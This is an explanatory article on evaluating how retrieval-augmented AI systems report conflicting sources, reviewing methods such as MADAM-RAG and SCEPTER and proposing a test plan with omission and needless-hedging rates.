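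For example, one document gives Michael Jordan's birth year as 1963 and another gives it as 1956. Both are right, because the first is about the basketball player and the second is about a professor. A third document gives a false date, 1998. The system should report the first two years, identify the person each belongs to, and leave out the third.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 500 questions that combined ambiguous names, false documents and irrelevant ones. A response counted as correct only if it included every valid answer and no false one. With Llama 3.3 70B, MADAM-RAG got 34.4% right, compared with 32.6% when the model read all the documents in one prompt. With Qwen2.5 72B, the figures were 26.4% and 20.6%. MADAM-RAG also did better than a single prompt when one valid answer had three supporting documents and the other had one.

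The aggregator made answers more precise, but it also omitted slightly more of the correct ones. Wang and colleagues consider this acceptable because repeating misinformation can do more harm than omitting an answer. For the quality manager, omitting Lab A's report could be the worse mistake. Using separate readers guarantees that one reads Lab A's page by itself, but the aggregator still receives ten answers for Lab B and one for Lab A unless the system removes the copies first.

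These tests also can't show whether the aggregator would preserve an unsettled dispute like the one between the labs, because they don't include one. The valid answers differ because they concern different people, and the researchers know which documents are false.

Calling a system "transparent" can also suggest more than it provides. *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Transparent Conflict Resolution. It calculates how closely a retrieved text matches the question's topic, how factually consistent the two are, and whether the model could answer from memory. The method uses these three numbers to guide the model's answer. Developers can inspect the numbers, but the reader still gets one answer.

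The method detected conflicts with an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.71 for ordinary prompting. But it deals with conflicts between a document and the model's own memory. The model has no memory of the manager's batch, so the method wouldn't help it compare the labs. Ye and colleagues also report that misleading documents overrode correct knowledge less often, but their table shows the rate rising from 19.5% to 61.9% on one test with Llama 3 8B. The paper may have mislabelled that measure.

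A clinical system called SCEPTER comes closer to what the manager needs because it lists contradictions as a separate output. *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) describes how the system tries to avoid reporting false contradictions. It counts two claims as contradictory only if they describe opposite relationships and their texts have a similarity between 0.5 and 0.8. It treats pairs below 0.5 as being about different topics and pairs at 0.8 or above as duplicates.

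The upper limit on similarity is meant to prevent false alarms, but it could discard the clearest contradictions. "The batch is contaminated" and "the batch is not contaminated" differ by one word, so their similarity score could easily be high enough to mark them as duplicates. Ye and colleagues found that one small text-comparison model placed paraphrases and contradictions in the same cluster.

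### A test plan

A good test needs both contested and settled questions. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) includes tasks of this kind, which use simple programs to count hedging phrases and look for disclaimers. Such programs are cheap and consistent, but they can't distinguish "results may vary" from a sentence that gives both labs' findings. The following plan grades what the answer tells the reader:

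1. Write the questions in pairs that differ in only one document. In the contested version, Lab A reports 0.9 and Lab B reports 0.1. In the settled version, both report 0.1. Add pairs from real documents in the field where people will use the system.
2. Make some settled cases look contested. The labs might use different wording or test different batches, or an old result might appear beside its correction. These cases show whether the system invents contradictions.
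3. Ask two people to label each case independently, before they see any answers. They should list the positions and the independent sources behind each one. Set aside cases on which they can't agree.
4. Give the system the documents with its usual prompt, then repeat the test with the documents in reverse order. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, use both orders in their tests of health questions.
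5. Test the search separately by checking whether it finds both labs' reports. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) describes a system that searches for supporting and contradicting evidence in separate steps, which would make a failure easier to trace.
6. Have people grade a random sample of answers without knowing which system wrote them. The sample should include answers that a model grader passed, since checking only the failures would miss errors that it overlooked.

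The plan produces two main figures. The *omission rate* is the share of contested questions for which the answer leaves out a position or doesn't attribute it to its source. The *needless hedging rate* is the share of settled questions for which the answer suggests a dispute that the documents don't contain. Graders should also record whether an answer contains an invented reason for a disagreement or a wrong count of sources. If one position has much better support, they should check separately whether the answer makes that clear.

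| What the system always does | Omission rate | Needless hedging rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gives one answer without a warning | 100% | 0% |
| Adds "sources may disagree" | 100% | 100% |
| Describes two opposing sides | 0% | 100% |
| Describes a dispute only when there is one | 0% | 0% |

An average would hide these differences. A system that never reports a dispute and one that always does would both average 50%, although they need opposite fixes.

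The test also needs enough pairs to detect a change. If a system omits the disagreement in 20 of 100 contested cases, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points. With 400 cases and the same omission rate, it is about 4 points, which is small enough to detect a moderate improvement but not the tiny changes that Liu and colleagues found when they asked for balance.

A test set with equal numbers of contested and settled questions is useful for measuring omission and needless hedging, but real questions won't be evenly divided. Suppose 5% of the questions a system receives are contested, and it omits the disagreement on 20% of those and hedges needlessly on 10% of the settled ones. In 1,000 questions, it would correctly report 40 disputes and report another 95 that don't exist, so only about 30% of the disputes it reported would be real. If needless hedging fell to 1%, about 81% would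 be real.
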